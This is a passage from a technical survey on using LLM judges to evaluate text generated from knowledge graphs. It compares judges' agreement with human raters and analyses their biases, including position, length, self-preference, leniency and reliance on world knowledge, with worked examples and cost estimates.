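| writer: Ray Griggs (director) | written by Ray Griggs | directed by Ray Griggs |
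| nationality: USA | is American | was born in the USA |
| language: Austrian German | speaks Austrian German | has Austrian German as its official language |

An evaluator who accepts "official language" as a paraphrase should move it to the other column. The prompt should also point out placeholder dates such as those in LAGRANGE, or the judge may accept a false date.

The judge also needs an explanation of any special markers in the data. Some DART graphs come from tables and use the placeholder TABLECONTEXT as the subject of a triple. A judge might mistake this for a real entity and flag the text for omitting it. Priyanka and colleagues explain in their DART prompt that the placeholder stands for the whole table or record, and that the object of a "title" relation is the table's title, which the text does not have to repeat word for word.

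Mistakes in a prompt are easy to miss. The prompts that Lango and Dušek used for omissions and additions contain an instruction to identify only fluency errors, followed immediately by one to ignore fluency. The first was probably left over from another prompt. The judge marked omissions in 53% of the fine-tuned BART system's outputs, while specialists found them in 25% of a smaller sample. Nobody tested whether the contradictory instructions contributed to the difference.

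Requiring the judge to cite evidence can reduce false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the source sentences and made the judge cite one for each error, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, and recall fell by only half a point. For a graph, the evaluator could number the triples and ask the judge which one the text contradicts. An unsupported addition has no triple to cite, so the judge should quote the added words instead.

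Evaluators also need labelled outputs to compare versions of the prompt. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) used one hand-annotated set of texts to choose the prompt and another to check the human annotators. If evaluators choose a prompt and measure its accuracy on the same labels, they will overestimate its accuracy.

### Choosing and running the judge

It is better to use a judge from a different model family than the systems under test, because a judge may give higher scores to text from its own family. The WebNLG study by Priyanka and colleagues used DeepSeek and GLM as judges, and neither shared a family with any of the six systems. Lango and Dušek used Llama 3.3 70B to judge outputs that included its own, which makes its favourable scores for that system harder to interpret.

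Temperature controls how random the model's choice of words is. Song and colleagues set it to 0 and fixed the random seed to make the results as repeatable as possible. Kumar and colleagues instead ran their main judge three times at a temperature of 0.3 and took the majority answer for yes/no labels. For free-text error reports, they kept every error that appeared in any run, which finds more real errors but also produces more false alarms.

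Explanations help people check a judge's verdicts. An explanation may also influence the verdict, but only if it comes first, because a language model writes from left to right. Song and colleagues' format puts the reason before the error type, while BinEval's puts the explanation after the verdict. Extra writing does not always help, though. When Kumar and colleagues had a judge restate a long source before checking a summary, its accuracy fell from 0.700 to 0.665.

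A structured format such as JSON lets software read the judge's answers, but long responses may be cut off. The software that Song and colleagues used then kept the last valid part. This gives every output a result, but errors near the end of the text may be missing because the judge lists errors in order. Counting the incomplete responses would show whether this matters, but rerunning them is safer than keeping the partial results.

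The cost depends mainly on the length of the input, the number of judgements and the price of the model. Song and colleagues spent about $500 on two judges for all their systems, including many inputs of several thousand tokens. WebNLG graphs are much shorter. If each judgement takes 800 tokens of input and 150 of output, one pass over the 1,779 graphs in the 2020 test set would cost about $1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $14 with Claude Opus 4.8, at the prices that Kumar and colleagues list. A second judge or a separate coverage check is therefore affordable for most evaluations. The 72,000 pairwise judgements in the earlier example would cost about $44 with Gemini and $558 with Claude.

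## How well judges agree with people, and which errors they miss

Researchers compare LLM judges' verdicts with people's because even a carefully prompted judge can be wrong. Judges and people agree moderately on single outputs and usually much better on systems' average scores. Agreement also depends on the type of error.

### Agreement on single outputs

In *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation*, Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues (2025) tested 29 automatic methods against human ratings of how well a text represents its triples. They used two sets of 100 texts. The first was a random sample from the human evaluation of the 2017 WebNLG task. For the second, they collected new graphs about people and cities from DBpedia and ran five systems on them, so no method could have seen these graph-text pairs in training. Three people rated each text on a three-point scale. Three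 LLM judges used the same scale, and the researchers also averaged the judges' scores into an ensemble.

The table gives Pearson correlations with the human ratings for some methods. The researchers ran every method twice, once with the triples in their original format and once with the separators removed.

| Method | WebNLG 2017, original | WebNLG 2017, reformatted | New graphs, original | New graphs, reformatted |
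|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge ensemble | 0.635 | 0.367 | 0.716 | 0.720 |
| Command R+ | 0.518 | 0.214 | 0.727 | 0.729 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.644 | 0.689 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.531 | 0.362 | 0.567 | 0.488 |
| BLEURT | 0.530 | 0.501 | 0.713 | 0.733 |
| METEOR | 0.206 | 0.379 | 0.296 | 0.306 |
| BLEU | 0.228 | 0.198 | 0.400 | 0.127 |

The judge ensemble correlated best with human ratings on WebNLG 2017, at 0.635, and BLEURT correlated best on the new graphs, at 0.733. With only 100 texts, a correlation of 0.635 has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.50 to 0.74, so BLEURT's lead of 0.004 over Command R+ is too small to show a real difference.

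The low figures for BLEU and METEOR may be misleading because Huidrom and colleagues compared each output with the input triples, not with human-written references. A triple such as "Binignit | ingredient | Sweet potato" has no articles or verbs, so even a perfect sentence shares few n-grams with it. In Shimorina's study of the same 2017 evaluation, which used references, METEOR reached a correlation of 0.73, higher than the ensemble's 0.635, although the samples and the type of correlation differ. Huidrom and colleagues' results therefore give no reason to prefer these judges to METEOR on WebNLG 2017 when good references exist.

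*The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation* (Sedoc, Mille and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition in generating text from graphs of two to seven triples. People and four LLMs followed the same instructions to rate 8,280 English and 3,240 Spanish texts from 1 to 7 on omissions, additions, grammar and fluency. In English, LLM and human ratings of the same criterion mostly correlated at 0.4 to 0.5. In Spanish, with only three systems, the correlations were mostly 0.5 to 0.7 for omissions and additions and 0.3 to 0.4 for grammar and fluency.

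Disagreement among the human raters lowers these correlations. Sedoc and colleagues measured it with Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, but allows any number of raters. For the English texts, alpha was 0.64 for omissions and 0.67 for additions, but only 0.47 for grammar and 0.43 for fluency. Even a perfect judge could not closely match ratings that disagree this much. The Spanish raters agreed much better on fluency, with an alpha of 0.72, but the judges still correlated poorly with them, so disagreement among raters can't fully explain the low correlations.

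Newer judges can do better. Kochelka, Papáček and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input*, rated the faithfulness of 540 texts from 1 to 5. The texts described triples about Czech and Slovak topics in English, Czech, Slovak and Upper Sorbian, a language with about 25,000 speakers. Claude Opus 5 gave the same score as the human annotators for 68% of the texts and a score within one point of theirs for 89%. Its weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was 0.776.

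DeepSeek V4 Pro reached a kappa of only 0.555, although the researchers had used that model to refine the prompt. On 108 further texts, its kappa fell to 0.350, while that of Claude Opus 5 stayed at 0.755. The choice of judge therefore mattered greatly, even with the same prompt. The researchers included many low-scoring texts because most outputs would otherwise have received a 5. These figures may therefore not hold for an ordinary sample.

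Agreement also depends on who the human raters are. Narayanan (2026), in *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, compared one judge with two groups of people who had rated the same 1,600 summaries. The judge's scores correlated at 0.43 to 0.61 with those of three experts, but only at 0.03 to 0.07 with those of five crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' average ratings were reliable, so they were not answering at random. The raters in the GEM task were crowdworkers, while Kochelka and colleagues did the rating themselves, so some of the difference in agreement between the two studies may come from the raters rather than from better judges.

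### Why reformatting the triples lowered agreement

Huidrom and colleagues tested a slight reformatting, in which their program replaced vertical bars, underscores and line-break markers with spaces and then removed extra spaces. On WebNLG 2017, the judge ensemble's correlation with people fell from 0.635 to 0.367, and Command R+ lost more than half of its correlation. Most of the other methods improved slightly.

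The researchers attribute this to memorisation. The WebNLG data had been public for years, so it was almost certainly in the judges' training data. A judge could then recognise that a graph and a text belong together without checking the facts, and the new format would prevent that recognition. On the new graphs, the same change barely affected the ensemble, which supports this explanation.

The two datasets also differ in structure. In each of the new graphs, all triples have the same subject, so a reader can tell where each triple starts even without separators. WebNLG graphs can be chains, as in the binignit example. Without separators, part of that graph becomes "Binignit ingredient Sweet potato Sweet potato order Solanales", which is harder to divide correctly. The judges may therefore have lost information about the graph's structure rather than a cue to their memory. Giving them WebNLG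 triples with a different but equally clear separator would help distinguish the two explanations.

Priyanka and colleagues acknowledge that their judges might also have memorised the benchmarks, which would make agreement with people on WebNLG a poor guide to a judge's accuracy on private data. But the ensemble agreed with people better on the new graphs than on WebNLG, so it did not need familiar data to reach a moderate correlation.

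### Omissions, wrong facts and unsupported additions

A single correlation doesn't show which errors a judge misses. To find out, Priyanka and colleagues labelled the outputs of the fine-tuned T5-large and the prompted Nemotron-3-Ultra for the same 110 WebNLG 2017 graphs. One author answered the judges' three faithfulness questions for each text and noted any missing triples. A second author reviewed every failure the first had recorded and every fault only a judge had reported, and made the final decision.

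| Error | Cases found by people | Found by DeepSeek | Found by GLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with an omission, T5-large | 11 | 10 | 9 |
| Outputs with an omission, Nemotron | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Contradictions and corrupted names, T5-large | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Unsupported additions, both systems | 12 | 1 | 0 |

The judges were good at finding omissions and named the same missing triples as the people did. They also reported omissions in a few other T5-large outputs, six for DeepSeek and four for GLM, where the text had stated a triple wrongly or left out a qualifier. A developer who followed up these reports would still have found an error.

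The judges also found most of the contradictions and corrupted names, all of which were in T5-large's outputs. But they missed 11 of the 12 unsupported additions, which the researchers call elaborations. Nine of these were in Nemotron's outputs and were the only faithfulness errors people found in them. DeepSeek flagged six Nemotron outputs as unfaithful, but people had judged five of them faithful. GLM flagged two, both wrongly. For Nemotron, the judges' agreement with people was close to chance.

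The second author could see the judges' explanations, which may have biased the final labels towards the judges' verdicts. The high detection rates for omissions and wrong facts could therefore be somewhat too high. The result for additions is harder to explain this way, because there the final labels contradict the judges. All the detection rates are upper limits, since any error that both the first author and the judges missed was not counted. The sample contains only twelve additions, so the result is compatible with a true detection rate of up to 38%, but even at that rate the judges would miss most additions.

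On the full test set, the judges did catch some overstated relations, such as "county seat" for "largest city", which can be compared with a triple in the graph. Additions about something the graph doesn't mention are harder to detect, perhaps because the judge has no triple to compare them with and must detect that support is missing.

Another possible reason is that the judge relies on knowledge from its training. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) studied judges that compare an answer to a question with a reference answer. When the reference conflicted with what the judges had learned in training, they tended to follow their training. The problem almost disappeared when the researchers changed the reference to match that training. Similarly, a judge that already associates binignit with the Philippines might accept that statement although no triple supports it. Priyanka and colleagues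 did not test this explanation.

Other studies also show judges disagreeing about additions. Song and colleagues compared the error counts that GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave each output. The correlation, averaged over five kinds of text, was 0.68 for incorrect facts and 0.26 for unsupported additions. Three human annotators agreed about equally well on both, with an alpha of 0.55 for incorrect facts and 0.53 for additions.

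Some of the disagreement between the judges is about which label to use. In the weather forecasts that people also checked, GPT-5.1 marked 20 passages as unsupported and 7 as misleading, while Gemini marked 1 as unsupported and 57 as misleading. For descriptions of Wikidata entities, the closest of the five to graph-to-text generation, the correlation was 0.75 for additions and 0.52 for incorrect facts. So judges can be consistent about additions when the input is a short list of facts. This doesn't show that they are accurate, because two judges also agree when both miss the same addition.

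Kochelka and colleagues found a much larger gap between judges on short sets of triples. They asked each generator whether its input was true, invented or counterfactual (containing false facts about real things). DeepSeek V4 Pro reported unsupported content in 10.7% of the outputs for inputs that the two largest generators classified as counterfactual, while another judge, Kimi K3, reported it in 0.7%. The rate of unsupported content reported by one judge is therefore weak evidence of the true rate.

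### How missed additions distort a comparison

A judge that misses one type of error favours systems that mostly make that type. The counts below come from the same 110 graphs.

| Outputs with a faithfulness error | T5-large | Nemotron-3-Ultra |
|---|---|---|
| According to people | 14 | 9 |
| According to DeepSeek | 21 | 6 |
| According to GLM | 14 | 2 |

The human counts for the two systems do not differ significantly. If both systems were equally likely to produce a faulty output, a gap at least this large would arise about 36% of the time. T5-large appears more than three times as likely to be unfaithful by DeepSeek's counts, and seven times as likely by GLM's.

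The judges are still right about part of the difference, because T5-large produced all ten contradictions and corrupted names and 11 of the 12 outputs with omissions, a split too uneven to be chance. Priyanka and colleagues therefore recommend reading the faithfulness scores as rates of contradictions and corrupted names, on which the prompted systems are clearly better. Someone who publishes museum labels or medical summaries, where a plausible but unsupported detail can do harm, could not use these scores to choose between the systems. The researchers labelled only one prompted system, Nemotron, so the others may add unsupported content more or less often.

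### Agreement on whole systems

Agreement rises sharply when researchers average the scores for each system. The first two rows of this table give correlations and the third gives Krippendorff's alpha.

| Comparison | Single outputs | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| LLM judges and people, GEM task in English | Mostly 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.89 to 0.94 |
| GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, Song and colleagues | 0.666 | 0.955 |
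| Three people, Song and colleagues | 0.58 | 0.90 |

People's agreement with one another rises in the same way, so the effect is not peculiar to LLMs. It comes from averaging. Suppose that a share p of a system's outputs are faulty, and that the judge flags a share R of the faulty outputs and a share F of the correct ones. The share of all outputs that it flags is then:

$$q = R\,p + F\,(1-p)$$

If R and F are the same for systems A and B, the difference between their flagged shares is:

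$$q_A - q_B = (R - F)(p_A - p_B)$$

The judge will therefore rank the systems correctly, given enough outputs, as long as it flags faulty outputs more often than correct ones. For example, suppose 20% of A's outputs and 10% of B's are faulty, and the judge catches 70% of faulty outputs and wrongly flags 10% of correct ones. It flags 22% of A's outputs and 16% of B's. More than half of its flags on B are wrong, but it still ranks the systems correctly. Random variation would reverse the order about one time in seven with 100 outputs per system, and almost never with 1,000.

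This argument fails if the judge's accuracy differs between the systems. Suppose A has corrupted names in 10% of its outputs and B has unsupported additions in 15%, and the judge finds 90% of the corrupted names but only 10% of the additions. Even with no false alarms, it flags 9% of A's outputs and 1.5% of B's, so B is flagged one-sixth as often as A although more of its outputs contain errors. Judging more outputs would not correct this ranking, but would make it look more certain.

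The GEM results show how close the rankings can be in practice. These are the average English scores for omissions, where 7 means that nothing is missing:

| System | People | LLM judges |
|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.89 | 6.85 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.58 | 6.57 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.57 | 6.78 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.43 | 6.56 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.73 | 6.19 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.47 | 5.46 |

The judges' ranking differed from people's only in placing RDFpyrealb above DipInfo-UniTo, two systems that people scored 0.01 points apart. On the other three criteria, the judges also reversed only neighbouring systems that people could not reliably tell apart. But the judges' scores were far from interchangeable with people's, since the judges often gave the maximum of 7, and their 6.19 corresponded to a 4.73 from people.

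Two kinds of text did noticeably better with the judges than with people: the output of RDFpyrealb, a rule-based system whose grammar and fluency people rated lowest, and the human-written WebNLG references. In the part of the data that included the references, people ranked them sixth of eight for omissions, while the judges ranked them third. Sedoc and colleagues suggest that awkward wording lowers people's ratings of content, and people's ratings of content and writing were closely related. The judges may therefore have been more accurate about RDFpyrealb. The judges may also have ranked the references higher because they had memorised them, since the texts had been public for years.

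Wide differences between systems also inflate these correlations, as *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) points out for search engines. In Song and colleagues' study, errors per weather forecast ranged from 1.86 to 16.66 among the versions of one model family.

Their comparison of GPT-5.1 with people is encouraging but small. Three of the researchers marked errors in the outputs of four systems, using 12 inputs from each of the five kinds of data. GPT-5.1's average error counts correlated with theirs at above 0.90 for three kinds, 0.83 for Wikidata descriptions and 0.73 for ice hockey reports. With four systems, a correlation has to reach 0.95 to be statistically significant, and none of the five does. The error counts also exclude omissions, so the comparison does not test how well GPT-5.1 ranks systems on coverage.

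Rankings from different judges can also differ widely. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five judges compare 4,000 pairs of chatbot answers that users had already voted on. They used Kendall's tau, which is 1 for the same order and −1 for the reverse, to compare each judge's ranking of nine chatbots with the users' ranking. Tau ranged from 0.17 to 0.89 across the five judges.

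Two judges reproduced the users' preference in 22 of 23 pairs of chatbots with 25 verdicts. Another judge, GPT-6 Luna, did not reliably reproduce it in 16 of the 23, even with up to 100 verdicts per pair. Users vote for the answer they like, a looser standard than faithfulness to a graph, and GPT-6 Luna ran with its reasoning turned off. The result still fits the calculation above, since extra verdicts reduce random error but not a judge's consistent preference for some systems.

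Kochelka and colleagues met the same problem with triples when testing whether generators are less faithful to input that contradicts their prior knowledge. They had two judges score the same set of more than 30,000 outputs. The drop in faithfulness was 0.177 points on the five-point scale with DeepSeek V4 Pro as the judge and 0.049 with Kimi K3. The researchers trusted Kimi's figure because its scores had matched the human labels better. With DeepSeek alone, they would have reported an effect more than three times as large, and the sample size would have made it look reliable.

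## Biases of LLM judges and how to control them

A bias is a consistent error in one direction, so scoring more outputs doesn't remove it. For graph-to-text generation, researchers have directly measured position bias and differences in leniency. Most evidence on the other biases comes from summaries, medical answers and chatbot conversations, so their size on short texts generated from triples is uncertain.

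### Position

An LLM judge that compares two texts may favour one because of its place in the prompt. Wang and colleagues measured this on graph-to-text outputs by showing the judge every pair in both orders. Without position bias, the two positions would win equally often.

| Criterion | Gemma 4: first text wins | Gemma 4: second text wins | Qwen 3.6: first text wins | Qwen 3.6: second text wins |
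|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | 52.5% | 39.1% | 51.8% | 31.5% |
| Faithfulness | 29.6% | 25.9% | 26.5% | 23.6% |
| Coverage | 42.2% | 22.9% | 36.7% | 26.7% |

Both judges favoured the first text on every criterion, though the bias was weakest for faithfulness. Wang and colleagues describe it as strongest for fluency, which is true of Qwen 3.6, but Gemma 4 had a larger gap on coverage (19 points) than on fluency (13 points).

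In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) propose one explanation for position bias, which is that judges rely on position when they can't tell which text is better. They had four judges compare summaries of Guardian science articles. When the judges had to pick a winner, reversing the order of the summaries changed the winner for 24% to 53% of pairs. But the summaries in those pairs were barely more similar to each other than the summaries in the other pairs, so the support for this explanation is weak.

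The position of the article in the prompt also affects which summary the judge chooses. With the article before the summaries, DeepSeek-V3.1 chose whichever summary came first in both orders for 52% of pairs, and whichever came second for 1%. With the article after the summaries, these figures were 7% and 26%. In seven of the eight combinations of judge and layout, the judge favoured the summary next to the article. If graphs have the same effect, putting the graph at the top of the prompt will favour the first text.

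Position bias also differs between judges. In *BayesJudge* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict depended on the order of the texts for 908 pairs of summaries. It chose whichever summary came second in 794 of these pairs and whichever came first in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's verdict depended on the order for only 142 pairs, and these were split more evenly between the two positions. Evaluators therefore have to measure the bias of the judge and prompt they use.

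Running about 100 pairs in both orders is enough for a first check. Some conflicts will be random. If the judge picks the better text with probability p each time, independently of the order, the two verdicts conflict with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. On average, half of these conflicts favour the first position and half the second. A conflict rate above 50% or a lopsided split is a sign of position bias. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026), a study of chatbot answers, found conflicting verdicts for 55% of pairs, and for 79% with the judge from the Gemma 2 family.

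The usual control is to have the judge compare each pair of texts in both orders and count conflicting verdicts as ties, as Wang and colleagues did. Suppose a judge compares systems A and B on 100 graphs. It picks A in both orders on 40 graphs, B in both orders on 20, and whichever text comes first on the other 40, which count as ties.

| Method | A wins | B wins | Ties | A's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
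| A always first | 80 | 20 | 0 | 80% |
| B always first | 40 | 60 | 0 | 40% |
| Both orders, a tie counts as half a win | 40 | 20 | 40 | 60% |
| Both orders, ties left out | 40 | 20 | 40 | 67% |

If the judge sees each pair of texts in only one order, that order decides which system wins. Judging each pair in both orders fixes this but doubles the number of judgments, and Awuni and colleagues point out that it also discards information. If A's text was better on 30 of the 40 tied graphs, its true win rate is 70%, and the ties have pulled it down to 60%. A win rate of 67% corresponds to an Elo lead of 120 points, while 60% corresponds to a lead of only 70. The ratings in Wang and colleagues' study may therefore understate the differences between systems. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately lets readers see how much the ties affect the result.

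Evaluators can also let the judge declare a tie. In experiments by Zarei and colleagues, this option alone made verdicts less consistent when the order of the summaries changed in six of eight settings. It worked better when the judge also wrote an analysis of each summary before comparing them. With criterion-by-criterion comparisons, this combination reduced disagreement between orders by 44% to 65%. However, the judges named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The study used no human labels, so it does not show whether the verdicts also became more accurate.

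Rating one output at a time doesn't avoid the problem entirely. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) found in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* that judges favour scores at certain positions in the list of options, and that the order of the criteria also changes the scores. Averaging over a few random orders reduced the error from the list of options for most models, but required one extra call per order. Someone using BinEval's three faithfulness questions could shuffle them in the same way.

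### Length and elaboration

A longer text often contains more information, so a preference for length can look like good judgement. In Zarei and colleagues' study, the longer summary won 74% of decided comparisons. After they held every summary to within about 10% of a target length, the average difference in length was about one word, and the longer summary won 57%. Some of the original preference may have been justified, because the longer summaries could have covered more of the article.

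*Judging the Judges* (2026) separates length from content with two comparisons. In one, the longer answer adds words but no substance, so a good judge should call a tie or prefer the shorter answer. In the other, the shorter answer is a truncated copy of the longer one, so the judge should prefer the longer one. Three judges favoured the padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where 0 is neutral. Claude slightly favoured the shorter answers, with a score of −0.12. All four judges preferred the complete answer to the truncated one at least 88% of the time.

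*Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of chatbot questions. The largest bias it measured was 0.010, and it suggests that the problem has shrunk over the last two generations of models. The two studies measure the bias differently, so their numbers are not comparable, but their results are a good reason to test a judge for length bias on the actual task before correcting for it.

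For two of the binignit triples, a correct text is "Sweet potato is a flowering plant of the order Solanales." An evaluator can compare it with invented variants such as these:

| Variant | Text | Correct verdict on the variant |
|---|---|---|
| Padded | "Sweet potato is a flowering plant, and the order to which this plant belongs is Solanales." | Equal on content |
| Elaborated | "Sweet potato, a popular root vegetable, is a flowering plant of the order Solanales." | Worse on faithfulness |
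| Shortened | "Sweet potato is a flowering plant." | Worse on coverage |

The elaborated variant matters most in graph-to-text generation, because judges miss most unsupported additions and may even reward the extra detail.

Zarei and colleagues controlled length with a program that counted the words in each draft and sent it back to the model until it fit the required length. This took 1.4 to 5.1 attempts on average, depending on the model. The method suits summaries with a word limit, but a graph's facts determine how long its text should be, so a fixed target could make a system drop or invent facts. It is safer to leave the outputs unchanged and check whether the ranking holds among pairs of similar length, although this reduces the sample size.

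### The judge's own and related models

A judge may favour text written by itself or by a model from the same family. The main proposed explanation is that judges favour familiar text, meaning text to which they assign a high probability. Awuni and colleagues had four model families judge one another's chatbot answers. On average, judges assigned about twice as high a probability to each token in their own family's answers as to each token in other families' answers. Adjusting for this difference reduced the judges' preference for their own family by 61%, although the researchers note that this doesn't prove familiarity is the cause.

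This bias is easy to confuse with quality, because a good model's answers should win. Awuni and colleagues therefore compared how different judges treated the same model family's answers. The table gives the share of comparisons that each family won, with ties counted as half a win.

| Family | Own family's judge | Other judges | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 54.3% | 45.9% | 8.4 |
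| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0% | 54.4% | 7.6 |
| Yi 1.5 | 49.7% | 42.1% | 7.6 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2% | 50.9% | 3.4 |

The Qwen judge gave its own family the largest share of wins, but the other judges also rated Qwen's answers highly. The Yi judge favoured its own family as much as the Qwen judge did, even though it gave Yi a share of just under half. Anyone can test a judge for this bias by scoring all systems with it and at least two judges from other families.

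*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) also found that LLM judges favoured their own answers in medicine. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8% of this preference. Judges favoured answers from other models in their family about as much as their own.

Other studies found no self-preference bias. In Zarei and colleagues' study, GPT-OSS-120b rated its own summaries within 1.5 points of the other judges' estimate. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Kimi K2.6 scored its own texts 1.09 points higher than other models' texts, while Qwen3.6-35B-A3B scored its own 0.90 points lower. The apparent self-preference disappeared once the researchers controlled for other differences.

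A judge may vote for its own wrong answer simply because the question is too hard for it. To control for this, *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) compares that vote with the judge's vote for a wrong answer from a similarly capable model, and counts only the excess as self-preference. For graph-to-text generation, the equivalent would be to check whether a judge accepts corrupted names from its own model family more often than similar errors by other systems.

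No one appears to have measured this bias on graph-to-text outputs. Still, the average effect of 6.7 points in Awuni and colleagues' study is larger than most gaps between adjacent systems near the top of a well-known chatbot leaderboard. Using a judge from an unrelated model family avoids this bias but may rule out the most accurate judge available.

### Whether judges have a house style

If judges favour familiar wording, they could repeat the fault of overlap metrics by rewarding text that resembles their own phrasing instead of the references. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence that judges prefer text they find predictable, and warns that they may choose it over text that is factually better. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) identifies writing style as a factor in judges' preference for their own outputs.

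Evidence from graph-to-text generation is mixed on whether LLM judges are biased toward LLM prose. On WebNLG 2017, both judges used by Priyanka and colleagues gave their lowest fluency scores to the two fine-tuned systems, which had learned the crowdworkers' style. This could reflect such a bias, but the fine-tuned systems' output may actually have been less fluent. In the GEM task, the judges rated a rule-based system more favorably than people did, which is the opposite of what the bias would predict.

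A judge's preference for style probably affects its fluency scores and overall ratings more than its answers about individual triples. Whether a text says that sago is an ingredient doesn't depend on its style, and an LLM judge, unlike BLEU, can recognise the fact in many wordings.

To test whether a judge prefers the style of LLM-written text, an evaluator can collect human-written and LLM-written texts for the same graphs and have people confirm that all of them are complete and faithful. If the judge marks the human-written texts as incomplete or unfaithful more often, it is penalising their style. To control this bias, the evaluator can have the judge score content and fluency separately instead of asking for an overall preference, though this adds a second set of questions.

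### Leniency

Judges differ in how serious a fault must be before they report it. Priyanka and colleagues found GLM-5.3-Flash more lenient than DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on faithfulness and coverage but stricter on fluency. They conclude that rankings, but not absolute scores, are comparable across judges.

In their WebNLG 2017 results, DeepSeek gave GPT-5-mini a faithfulness score of 0.956, and GLM gave Granite 0.969. Someone who took these two scores from different papers would conclude that Granite was more faithful, but both judges ranked GPT-5-mini higher.

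DeepSeek found faults in 17.5% of T5-large's outputs and GLM in 12.1%, a ratio of about 1.4. For GPT-5-mini, the figures were 9.2% and 3.4%, a ratio of 2.7. The relative gap between the judges thus depends on which system they are scoring.

A judge's settings can matter as much as the choice of model. When Zarei and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-120b's reasoning effort from low to high, the share of ties fell from 12.7% to 2.3% on the same pairs of summaries.

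Evaluators can test for differences between judges, or between versions of one judge, by running both on the same outputs. They can control for these differences by using one judge with fixed settings for every system and rescoring the older systems whenever the judge changes, which requires keeping all the old outputs and paying for another pass. Even then, the scores remain relative to that judge unless human labels are available to correct them.

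### Prompt wording and repeated runs

Small changes to a prompt can change many verdicts. Zarei and colleagues compared two prompts that differed only in whether the judge could declare a tie. When a judge picked a winner under both prompts, the winner changed in 10% to 24% of cases. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost never declared a tie, but when the article came first, offering that option raised the share of verdicts for the first summary from 76% to 85%.

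An LLM judge can give different verdicts on the same prompt. Between identical runs, the two judges that did not reason before answering changed 2% to 4% of their choices, and the two that did changed 11% to 15%. Setting the temperature to 0 did not prevent these changes. GPT-5-mini has no temperature setting, and GPT-OSS-120b still samples randomly while it reasons. Overall rates were steadier than individual verdicts. The share of pairs on which a judge chose the same position in both orders varied by 1.3 to 5.7 points across three runs.

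An evaluator can separate the effect of prompt wording from random variation by running one prompt three times on about 100 outputs, then trying two rewordings with the same meaning. Any change beyond the variation between identical runs comes from the wording. A majority vote over several runs reduces random variation but not the effect of wording. To control that effect, the evaluator should fix the prompt before seeing the systems' scores and report how the results vary across the rewordings.

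Running each of three prompts three times costs nine times as much as a single run. At the prices given earlier, the nine runs cost about $9 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $126 with Claude Opus 4.8 on the 2020 WebNLG test set.

### World knowledge

A judge may accept a statement because it is true, even though the graph doesn't contain it. *Judging Against the Reference* provides the clearest evidence that judges rely on outside knowledge, but that evidence comes from question answering. For graph-to-text generation, Kochelka and colleagues used factual, counterfactual and fictional triples. Their two judges disagreed, but this doesn't show that either accepted a statement because it was true.

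In *Using Large Language Models for Zero-Shot Natural Language Generation from Knowledge Graphs*, Axelsson and Skantze (2023) describe a way to build suitable test graphs. They took 70 Wikidata graphs of seven triples each and made two altered copies of each. For the counterfactual copy, they replaced entities with others of the same type and sorted the dates so that fewer deaths came before births. For the fictional copy, they used GPT-3 to make up the names.

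Axelsson and Skantze used the graphs to test ChatGPT as a generator, not as a judge. It left out 2 of 490 triples from the factual graphs, 8 from the counterfactual ones and 13 from the fictional ones. It misstated 17, 12 and 9 triples respectively. Because a generator's errors change with the kind of graph, a test of the judge should not use newly generated texts. The evaluator should write the texts or alter existing ones, so that the correct verdict is known, as in these invented cases:

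| Case | Triple | Text | Correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| True addition | (Binignit, main ingredients, Sago) | "Binignit, a Filipino dessert, has sago as a main ingredient." | Unsupported |
| False addition | (Binignit, main ingredients, Sago) | "Binignit, a Peruvian dessert, has sago as a main ingredient." | Unsupported |
| Fictional name | (Morvalin, main ingredients, Sago) | "Morvalin, a Filipino dessert, has sago as a main ingredient." | Unsupported |
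| False triple, repeated | (Sweet potato, order, Poales) | "Sweet potato belongs to the order Poales." | Supported |
| False triple, corrected | (Sweet potato, order, Poales) | "Sweet potato belongs to the order Solanales." | Contradicts the graph |

A judge that relies on outside knowledge will accept the true addition more often than the false one or the one about Morvalin. It may also reject the text that faithfully repeats the false triple. If it accepts all three additions equally often, outside knowledge is not the cause, and the judge is probably failing to detect that they are unsupported.

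The simplest control is an explicit instruction. *Co-Evolving Structured Knowledge and Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) includes a judge prompt for the reverse task, extracting triples from text, that classifies "facts that are only true based on external knowledge" as hallucinated. Such a rule may not be enough, since Priyanka and colleagues' judges missed most additions despite being asked about them.

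A stronger control is to replace the real names with invented ones in both the graph and the output before judging. This removes the cue that connects binignit with the Philippines. But the replacement program has to find every form of each name and will miss misspelt ones, so the original text still needs a separate check for corrupted names.

### Panels of judges

A panel can offset the biases of individual judges, but only if its members make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured how far they do on about 1,000 items with known answers. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation of ρ, the panel carries as much information as this number of independent judges:

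$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

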